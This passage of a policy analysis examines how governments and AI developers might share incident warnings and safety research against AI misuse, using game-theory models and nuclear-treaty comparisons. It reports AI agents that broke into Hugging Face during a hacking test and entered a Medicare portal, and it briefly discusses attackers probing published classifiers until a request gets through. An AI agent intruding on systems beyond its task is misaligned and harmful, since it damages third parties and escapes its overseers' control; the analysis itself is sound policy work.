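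The delay had two parts with different causes. From June to August, OpenAI could not warn anyone because it did not know about the entry. Only better monitoring, not a promise to report incidents, would shorten that part of the delay. After learning of the entry, the company took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. An urgent warning does not require a finished investigation, though the company may have needed time to establish what the agent had done. Even the shortest possible delay was twice the five days the European code allows for a serious breach.

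OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The public did not know who was behind it until 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

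OpenAI could hardly have hidden its part in an attack that the victim had already announced. The Medicare entry would probably have been easier to hide, but OpenAI still reported it. It probably feared lawsuits, leaks by employees and the reaction if Australia found out some other way. It can't have been hoping that Australia would send similar warnings back. A company may therefore report to a foreign government for reasons unrelated to bargaining between states.

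Much of this also applies to deliberate misuse. When a criminal uses a hosted model, the developer again holds the logs, while the victim sees only an intruder in its network. The developer and the victim may also be in different countries. The developer has less to be ashamed of, since someone else committed the crime. Anthropic published its account of the espionage group GTG-1002 and warned the affected organisations without waiting for a treaty.

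Criminals react to publicity, which is a reason to keep a warning secret until the police have acted. A government will not report an attacker who works for it, so a warning channel between states can help against non-state attackers but can do little against those working for governments.

Open-weight models also make early warnings harder to give. If the Mombasa gang runs GLM-5.3 on its own server, Z.ai has no logs, so neither China nor anyone else has an early warning to send. Incident reports from developers mainly cover hosted models.

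A company can often warn a victim directly, which is usually quicker. A warning sent through official channels goes from the developer to its own government, then to a foreign government and finally to the victim. If each of these three handovers has a 90 per cent chance of working in time, the victim gets the warning in time in only 73 per cent of cases. The official route makes more sense where the victim would distrust a call from a foreign company, as a Chinese ministry probably would if OpenAI called.

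### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to discuss such a route during trade talks in September 2026. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that three days later China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI, held under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had also agreed on a formal mechanism that included an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm this.

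After the summit in Washington that week, both governments confirmed a channel in writing. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". China's State Council said it would take place "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

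China's interest did not fade immediately. On 29 September, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported this assurance from a spokesperson.

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports him saying that the countries were establishing a direct channel so that each could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he hoped to build it with China. Both accounts imply that the channel was not yet working more than six weeks after the summit.

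Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions that Bessent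 reported afterwards.

These statements do not establish that the promised November exchange took place. Yonhap had taken the American wording to refer to the Shenzhen meeting, and if a conversation between the presidents is enough, the promise was kept. But the Chinese commerce ministry had used "dialogue" for a meeting of officials within the trade talks. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed the next such meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin's photo caption for Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No official readout confirms that it took place on the 27th.

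Neither government has publicly defined an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The definition affects which government would have to warn the other. After an intrusion, the country whose company runs the model may know the most, and the other country needs that information. After a theft, the victim would have to admit its loss to a rival that may be the thief. After a market crash, both governments already know that something is wrong. Only intrusions are well suited to a warning, so an agreement that began with intrusions would avoid most of the trouble over definitions.

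The public statements also leave open who will staff the channel and what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, but they will not be checking network addresses themselves. The White House's cyber director might be a natural choice for the American end. KJZZ reports that Trump had just replaced the director after a series of technology outages.

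The leaders' next chance to settle these details was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they were expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations in general. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that China gave no timeline for it.

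### When both sides would keep reporting

A repeated game can model what would keep governments using such a channel. Suppose that in each round, each government learns of one incident that threatens the other. Reporting it lowers the sender's payoff by 2, through staff time, embarrassment and lost secrecy, and raises the receiver's by 5. If both report, each gains 3 per round. A government that stays silent while the other reports gains 5 in that round.

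In a single round, both governments would stay silent. If the rounds repeat and both follow the earlier rule of stopping for good after the first lapse, reporting for ever is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is again the weight on the next round, and silence is worth 5 once. Mutual reporting therefore holds if 3/(1 − d) is at least 5, so d must be at least 0.4. This threshold is the sender's loss from a report (2) divided by the receiver's gain (5), and it is easier to meet than the 2/3 needed in the earlier aggregate-effort game.

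The weight a government gives the next round also depends on how often rounds come. A government that doubts whether the arrangement will survive the year might value next year only 0.3 times as much as this year. If incidents come once a year, that weight is below the required 0.4 and the governments stop reporting. If they come once a month, the same yearly weight works out to about 0.9 per round, well above 0.4, and the governments keep reporting. Two governments that exchange small warnings every month are therefore more likely to keep their promises than two that use the channel only for catastrophes.

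The calculation assumes that each government finds out when the other has kept quiet. If it finds out only with probability q, a government that keeps quiet saves 2 now but risks losing 3 in every later round, so the governments will keep reporting only if q × 3d/(1 − d) is at least 2.

| Chance that a government discovers the other's silence | Minimum weight on the next round |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.40 |
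| One in two | 0.57 |
| One in five | 0.77 |
| None | No weight below 1 is enough |

The Hugging Face break-in belongs near the top of this table because the victim saw the attack, while a quiet entry into a portal belongs further down. For incidents near the bottom, the threat to stop reporting is nearly useless, so a government will report only if it has some other reason. Better network monitoring in the receiving country catches intruders and also makes it easier to notice when the other government has not reported an incident.

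A government may also fail to report an incident because its companies never told it, and it will then look as though it is hiding something. If each government misses an incident in one round out of ten, and the other always finds out, the rule of stopping for good after one lapse ends the cooperation after about five rounds on average. A more forgiving rule would suspend reporting for a month or two after a lapse. Governments could also require their own developers to report to them quickly, which would make such lapses rarer and ignorance harder to use as an excuse.

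### Unequal numbers and dangerous details

Even perfect detection does not help much if one country has many more incidents to report. Suppose the United States has two for each Chinese one. It loses 4 a round by reporting and gets 5 from China's reports, a net gain of 1, while China's net gain is 8. The United States now has to give the future a weight of at least 0.8 for taking part to be worthwhile. With three incidents to China's one, it has a net loss of 1 every round and no reason to take part, however much it cares about the future.

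Some imbalance of this kind is likely. American companies run the most capable hosted models, while several leading Chinese companies publish model weights and do not see how others use them. China might therefore receive many warnings and have few to send. The two governments could limit the duty to the most serious incidents, for which the benefit of a report far outweighs the burden of making it. They could also count other help from China, such as arresting criminals whom American companies have identified, which would bring the exchange closer to balance even if China sent fewer warnings.

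A report can also help the receiver attack somebody. If it explains how to get past a model's safeguards or describes an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, the receiving government's hackers can use that information before anyone fixes the problem. Suppose this raises the sender's loss from 2 to 4. The minimum weight then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and at a loss of 5 no weight below 1 is enough. The sender's own intelligence services may also object, because they would lose a flaw they were using.

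Leaving the method out of a warning solves most of this problem. If the warning gives only the target, the time and the source, the sender might lose 1 and the receiver gain 4. The net gain is still 3, but the minimum weight falls to 0.25. The receiver can then disconnect a machine, though it can't repair the weakness. This is another reason to separate urgent warnings, which rivals can exchange, from technical reports, which are safer in a club of developers and allied governments.

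### What a hotline could add

The best reason for a hotline is that one government might mistake an accident for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher LaRoche calls a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction". He argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. The Hugging Face case shows that the danger is realistic. If the victim had been a Chinese grid operator, Beijing might have spent four days wondering whether Washington was behind the attack before OpenAI worked out what had happened.

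In such a case the sender protects itself by calling. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that China would mistake a runaway American agent for a military operation, and that the United States would lose 30 in the resulting crisis. A call that prevents the mistake is worth 3 to the United States, which loses 2 by making it. Washington would then call even if China never warned it in return, much as a state in a privileged group supplies a good by itself.

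This reasoning is weaker for criminal misuse, because few governments would come close to war over a ransomware gang. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent, the call is worth only 0.3 to the sender, and any further incentive to call has to come from expecting warnings in return. A channel that works well for accidents could therefore carry very few warnings about crime.

A government would also find it hard to believe a rival that calls to say an intrusion was an accident, since a rival caught in a deliberate attack would say the same. A call is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, or if it includes details the victim can check, such as the addresses the agent used and when its developer shut it down. The governments would have to agree in advance on what evidence a caller provides, which is harder than setting up a phone line.

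Other doubts concern the two governments' intentions. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp*, thinks this year's summits served Beijing's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was describing relations as a whole, but a channel with no staff and no definition of an incident fits that description. Negotiating AI safety alongside trade puts it before officials with direct access to both presidents, but also makes it easy for either side to suspend the channel during a quarrel over tariffs or chips. The latest chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

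Kelly and colleagues' title goes on to say that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", which fits the arithmetic of frequent rounds. For misuse, that habit might develop more easily among police than among ministers. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had already produced good results and could go deeper. Officers who pursue fraudsters already have to exchange names and accounts, and many of the criminals who misuse AI will presumably be fraudsters. Adding the accounts that AI developers have banned would be a modest extension of that work. It would not need a definition of an AI incident, and police could handle a ransomware gang's account without involving a vice-premier.

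## Shared safety research and testing methods

A better way to stop a model from helping attackers can protect people everywhere for years, while a warning helps one country for as long as an attack lasts. If a laboratory in Toronto publishes a good classifier for requests about pathogens, developers in Beijing and Paris can start using it the same week, and the laboratory can keep using it.

A published method is close to a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best one that anybody finds. For example, two Belgian cryptographers designed the encryption method that the United States adopted as its Advanced Encryption Standard after an open competition. It now protects payments all over the world, and most of the countries that benefit paid nothing towards the design or the competition.

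In the earlier two-state example, a second contribution to a best-shot good was wasted. Research is different because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If five teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Having several states fund research on the same problem can therefore be worthwhile, although each would rather leave it to the others.

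Tests are harder to share than safeguards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions that scores can be misleadingly high when a model's training data overlaps with the test. A model that has seen a published list of dangerous requests may learn to refuse those and still answer similar ones. If one developer carelessly trains on the test, only its own models' scores are affected, but if the questions spread across the internet, every new model may train on them. Testers can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, which makes the test a club good.

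### A method protects only where developers use it

Shared research can produce safeguards without ensuring that companies adopt them. In May 2026, scientists, officials and company researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Their report, the Singapore Consensus, describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. Protection lags because companies have not adopted common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The report adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

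A safeguard still costs money to run after its method has been given away. Suppose one costs 6 to develop and 4 a year to run, mostly in wages and lost customers. It prevents harm worth 3 a year to the country whose companies run it and 10 a year to other countries. A government that receives the method for free saves the 6, but its country would still lose 1 a year by running the safeguard, so a self-interested government would not adopt it.

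One laboratory can discover a safety or testing method that the whole world can use, but adoption is closer to a weakest-link good because it depends on every company whose models are capable enough to be worth misusing.

### Safety research that also helps rivals

The main obstacle to sharing is that some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and sort safety work by how easily researchers can separate safety from capability. They consider it easier to separate them in tools that detect harmful content, safety-testing protocols, incident response plans, tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour, and basic features such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls. The harder cases include research on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), tests that require sophisticated AI reasoning,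 reliability improvements, and methods for supervising very capable models.

This is fairly encouraging for joint controls on misuse, because the separable list covers much of what the developer of a hosted model does to stop criminals. But the boundary between separable and inseparable work is uncertain, and testing appears on both sides of it. Tools for explaining a model's behaviour count as separable, but according to the same paper, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could enable more sophisticated and riskier applications.

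*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, gives a more specific reason to worry about interpretability. In a few cases, discoveries in the field have inspired more efficient model designs. These designs help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls, without making models safer. RAND also gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to respect freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

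Sharing can also help attackers. RAND points out that a test of hacking ability could help somebody train a model to hack. An attacker can also run a private copy of a published classifier and try thousands of wordings until one gets through. Good encryption remains secure after publication because it depends on a secret key that the user can change, but a classifier has no such key.

RAND partly agrees with the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a method that makes models more efficient, but a much weaker one for withholding a classifier that blocks requests about pathogens, since a Chinese company that gets one early gains hardly any advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

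### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues compare four fields in which rivals might cooperate. Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

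They judge each field by four risks. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than the country sharing its work. It could expose other secrets, as when two countries study how AI might attack their power grids and each has to explain how its own grid works. It could also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
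|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely if they only confirm known facts | Avoidable in many areas | Possible, especially with hardware and inspections | Possible, through a flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Particularly exposed to misuse and tampering |
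| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Depends on the subject | Small for shared questions, larger for joint tests |

Verification mechanisms do well because partners can limit checks to facts they both already know. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols do well because they consist mostly of existing knowledge written down.

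Hidden flaws are a realistic danger in both fields. In the 2000s, standards bodies approved Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Cryptographers widely believe that the US National Security Agency built a weakness into it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should work better for software, which anyone can inspect, than for chips.

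Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and say they did not try to assess the benefits of each field. This is an important gap for misuse, because the safest fields for cooperation are not necessarily the most useful. A common form for reporting incidents is safe to share but blocks no dangerous requests. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen shows which models need stronger safeguards, but it may contain knowledge that governments want to keep secret.

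Verification could still help indirectly. A foreign government cannot easily check a company's test results for an unreleased model. Verifiable audits, one of the subfields in the paper, would let the company prove that its reported results are genuine. Such audits would make a rule requiring tests before publication much more credible. The methods are immature, though, especially those that depend on secure hardware.

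### The lock on a nuclear weapon

The best-known case of a state giving safety technology to its main rival is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials wanted the locks because they feared that an ally might seize a weapon stationed in Europe or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to allies until there were plans to fit locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

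The United States had therefore already decided to pay for the technology when it shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why sharing was possible: both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

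Later attempts to share the technology with China and Pakistan faltered, although RAND thinks circumstances mostly favoured sharing. It attributes the failure partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. American policymakers also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

Contact between scientists does not guarantee lasting cooperation. American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together from 1994 on storing and monitoring nuclear material. The exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

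RAND concludes from the history of the lock that American experts should start meeting their Chinese counterparts before there is anything ambitious to agree on. It recommends topics such as risk management and incident reporting, which risk exposing fewer technical secrets. It also thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. RAND is more cautious here than Bucknall and colleagues, who favor cooperation on verification, a technical subject that may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

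The worry about Pakistan's readiness has a parallel in AI. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If China could control its models more reliably, it might use them in more weapons and critical systems. This is a serious objection to sharing methods that make AI more dependable in general, but it hardly applies to a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a bomb.

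### Who gains from using the safeguard

The nuclear comparison fits less well for adoption. The Soviet government had its own reason to fit the lock, which gave it better control over its weapons, so Washington did not have to reward it for doing so. A Chinese company that installs a classifier turns away some honest customers, and the benefit may go to people in another country, such as a hospital in Ohio that avoids an attack.

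In the earlier example, a government would refuse to run a safeguard that cost 4 a year and saved its own country 3. The nuclear lock was more like a safeguard that costs 1 a year and saves its owner 5. Giving away the design was therefore enough, because the recipient wanted to use it.

AI safeguards vary in how closely they resemble the lock. Safeguards against pathogens come fairly close because epidemics cross borders. Safeguards against fraud also protect the recipient if its own citizens are among the victims. Safeguards against hacking foreign targets resemble the lock least, particularly if the recipient's intelligence services want to hack those targets themselves.

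The closest match may be security for unreleased model weights. A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to keep thieves out, and people in other countries are also safer if criminals cannot steal it. Bucknall and colleagues propose joint standards for this, including ways for an inspector to confirm that security is adequate without seeing the weights. However, the most capable thief may be the other government, which would then be helping to block its own spying. Security is also pointless for a model whose developer intends to publish the weights, so such security will matter more if other Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models private.

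### What countries already produce together

Much shared research needs no agreement between governments. Academics share their results because publishing helps their careers. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

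The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a more deliberate effort. The Singapore government organised the meeting that produced it, and more than 100 people contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries outside the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs". Singapore is a good example because it builds none of the leading models, and both Chinese and American researchers are willing to meet there.

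The report looks for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together. It compares them to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate while competing to sell aircraft. Its examples include certain verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, thresholds for unacceptable danger, and certain evaluations. Including evaluations is optimistic, because Bucknall and colleagues, whom the report cites, found cooperation on them harder than on verification or protocols.

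Some of the report's research priorities could help with open-weight models. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The report calls this the hardest safeguard to remove after release at present. Its priorities also include research on making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge, and on testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

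Few of the people who most need to adopt these methods contributed to them. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI, which all publish model weights, or from CAISI, the American government's testing body. Researchers from other Chinese companies can take the ideas back to their employers, but they cannot commit a competitor to a filter that might make its model worse at biology.

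Governments play a larger part in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 29 governments back. The report is free to read and gathers evidence about risks and methods rather than developing new methods. Its 2024 interim edition drew on 30 countries, including the United States and China. A shared account of the evidence makes it harder for a government to dismiss a danger as a rival's propaganda, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may try to skew such reviews toward their national interests.

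Governments on friendly terms do most joint testing. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. A group founded that year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test with Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, software that two of its members had developed. The developers had already paid for these tools before the pilot and lost nothing when other members used them. China was not a founding member of the network.

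Such a club can share sensitive methods more safely than a group that includes rivals, but its members still need outside help. Bucknall and colleagues think worldwide cooperation is particularly valuable for testing models in different languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, which a team in Nairobi is more likely to notice. Multilingual testing is an aggregate-effort good, and countries without advanced models can contribute to it.

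### Starting behind the frontier

Rival states could begin joint research with the misuse of models that are no longer the most advanced. Criminals use these models because they are cheap and often open, and a state reveals less by discussing them than by discussing its newest ones. Nuclear security offers some precedent. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian scientists worked together to protect warheads and nuclear material, partly against theft, and shared general techniques instead of weapon designs.

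How far behind the frontier the states should start sharing depends on how quickly the benefits of sharing and the secrets lose their value. The table uses invented figures to show what each of two rivals gains and loses by sharing a safeguard method.

| Age of the models | Benefit to each | Loss to each from revealing secrets | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Six months | 4 | 1 | 3 |
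| Two years | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these figures, the rivals do best by sharing safety research on models about six months old. Sharing research on the oldest models gives away the least, but so many people already have copies of them that a new safeguard does little good.

Limiting shared research to older models has two problems. First, a trick for getting past an old model's safeguards may also work on its successor, so discussing an old weakness can reveal a current one. Second, some of the best safeguards for open models have to be applied before training. Researchers could develop a data filter on an old model, but it would protect people only if companies used it on the training data for their next model, which may well be at the frontier.

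Comparing tests of open-weight models avoids most of the difficulty. An American and a Chinese institute could each download GLM-5.3, run the same tasks and exchange scores. Neither would need access to the other's computers or to a private model, and each could keep secret its techniques for bringing out the model's full ability. If the American score were much higher, the Chinese testers would learn that they had underestimated the model, without learning how to match the result.

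This would be a modest project for experts working under the new dialogue between the two governments, and it would not oblige any company to adopt a safeguard. But it would help the governments prepare for a shared release threshold, because if they get different scores for the same model, they will also disagree about whether a company has crossed it.

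## Weapons-control regimes as models

People who write about AI often turn to weapons treaties, above all the nuclear one, partly because nuclear inspectors settled on a shared threshold decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country's first bomb. Governments have agreed on that number, though they may still argue over whether that much plutonium has gone missing.

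Most of these treaties restrain governments, while controls on AI misuse mainly concern criminals and terrorists. A treaty can therefore restrain governments successfully and still be a poor model for those controls.

### What the nuclear treaty exchanges

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons, but they promise not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

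The superpowers had not planned to compensate other countries for giving up the right to build nuclear weapons. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), Washington and Moscow had agreed by the end of 1966 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop the spread of weapons. But countries without the bomb, some of which American intelligence had thought capable of building one within a decade, refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unless they got something in return. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967. They had little choice, because they could not force other countries to give up the right to build weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2010).

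IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. They check that a plant's opening stock of plutonium, plus deliveries and minus shipments, equals what they find at the end of the period. But because measurements are never exact, a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose up to 80 kilograms without the accounts showing anything wrong. That is enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design.

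The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

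In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes this to a deadlock over Iran, which the United States accuses of keeping inspectors away from sites attacked in 2025. Members remain bound by the treaty when a review fails, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think the treaty has lost legitimacy.

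Nobody can say how many nuclear bombs the NPT prevented, because alliances also persuaded countries not to build them. Sharing civil nuclear technology may even have undermined the treaty. Stafford and Trager cite studies that link nuclear assistance to a higher chance of seeking weapons, although one of these also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. Exchanging AI technology for restraint would carry the same danger, because a country that later changes its mind keeps what it has learned.

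### Why rivals worked together

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other during the Cold War, but they cooperated to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, each shared nuclear technology with its allies. Soon afterwards, they created the International Atomic Energy Agency together, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

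Each new nuclear state was a problem for both superpowers. It might drag one of them into a war, and an ally with its own bomb had less reason to follow instructions. Keeping a third country from getting the bomb did not change the balance between the two. In the earlier best-shot example, a state stopped contributing once it expected to lose an advantage worth 3 over its rival. That loss is close to zero when two rivals keep a weapon from a third country.

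Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers. In their account, the superpowers coerced a few states, as a cartel would, and could do so only because most others had accepted the bargain voluntarily. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* traces the demand for bombs to many local rivalries, each a prisoner's dilemma, and shows that the superpowers could use a mix of threats and bribes. In a review published by ISSF, the historian Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider context, including how much the Soviet Union feared a West German bomb. If he is right, a shared dislike of proliferation may not have been enough to make the superpowers cooperate unless they were also worried about a particular country.

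In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) apply the precedent to AI. They point out that the Cold War rivals supported non-proliferation even as they competed to sell reactors abroad, and they argue that the United States and China have a similar common interest in stopping a rogue actor who might use a model to design a pathogen. This part of the analogy seems sound, because a terrorist group with a pathogen threatens both countries and stopping it gives neither an advantage over the other.

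However, cooperation on controls depends on states continuing to share an interest in them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia once helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme and impose sanctions on North Korea, but came to rely on both countries for arms during its war in Ukraine and now resists pressure on them. China has become protective of Iran, one of its largest oil suppliers. A hacking gang that robs American hospitals but not Chinese ones could divide the US and Chinese governments in the same way.

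### Suppliers who might undercut each other

A bargain with buyers achieves little if some supplier will sell to anyone. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods need an export licence and on the conditions of sale. The group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its guidelines are not legally binding.

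Whether suppliers can trust one another depends on how much the buyer's weapon would hurt them. Suppose two countries can each sell the equipment for a bomb. The sale brings in 3, which they split if both are willing to sell, and the bomb then does harm worth 2 to each of them. The table shows a supplier's net payoff when the harm is 2 and when it is 4.

| | Harm of 2: sell | Harm of 2: refuse | Harm of 4: sell | Harm of 4: refuse |
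|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other supplier sells | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −4 |
| The other supplier refuses | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When the harm is 2, each supplier does better by selling whatever the other does, so both sell and both end up worse off than if they had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 4, each supplier prefers to refuse as long as the other does too. This is an assurance game, in which the suppliers mainly need to be confident in each other. The same distinction could apply to countries whose companies publish AI models. A model that helps people make pathogens could harm its own country by more than the release earns, while a model that helps gangs rob foreigners might not.

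*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* concludes that fewer countries can obtain what they need for a bomb when nuclear suppliers form a cartel, but that competition between great powers makes a cartel harder to maintain.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had serious failures. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a private network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the parts for Libya came from a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the group. In 2008 the members exempted India from one of their main conditions after the United States lobbied for it, although India had never joined the NPT.

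### A model of the bargain for AI

Stafford and Trager ask whether sharing technology could also prevent a race in AI. Their preliminary working paper is about limiting AI development, not misuse. But it shows when an offer of technology can persuade a state to restrain itself, which matters for any deal in which the United States would give China something in return for keeping dangerous models private.

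The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and unlimited rounds. In each round, both decide whether to do research, which lowers a state's payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader then decides how much of its knowledge to share. Both states benefit from shared knowledge, while the leader gets the whole benefit of anything only it knows. Eventually some discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, benefits the winner in every later round and harms the loser. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.

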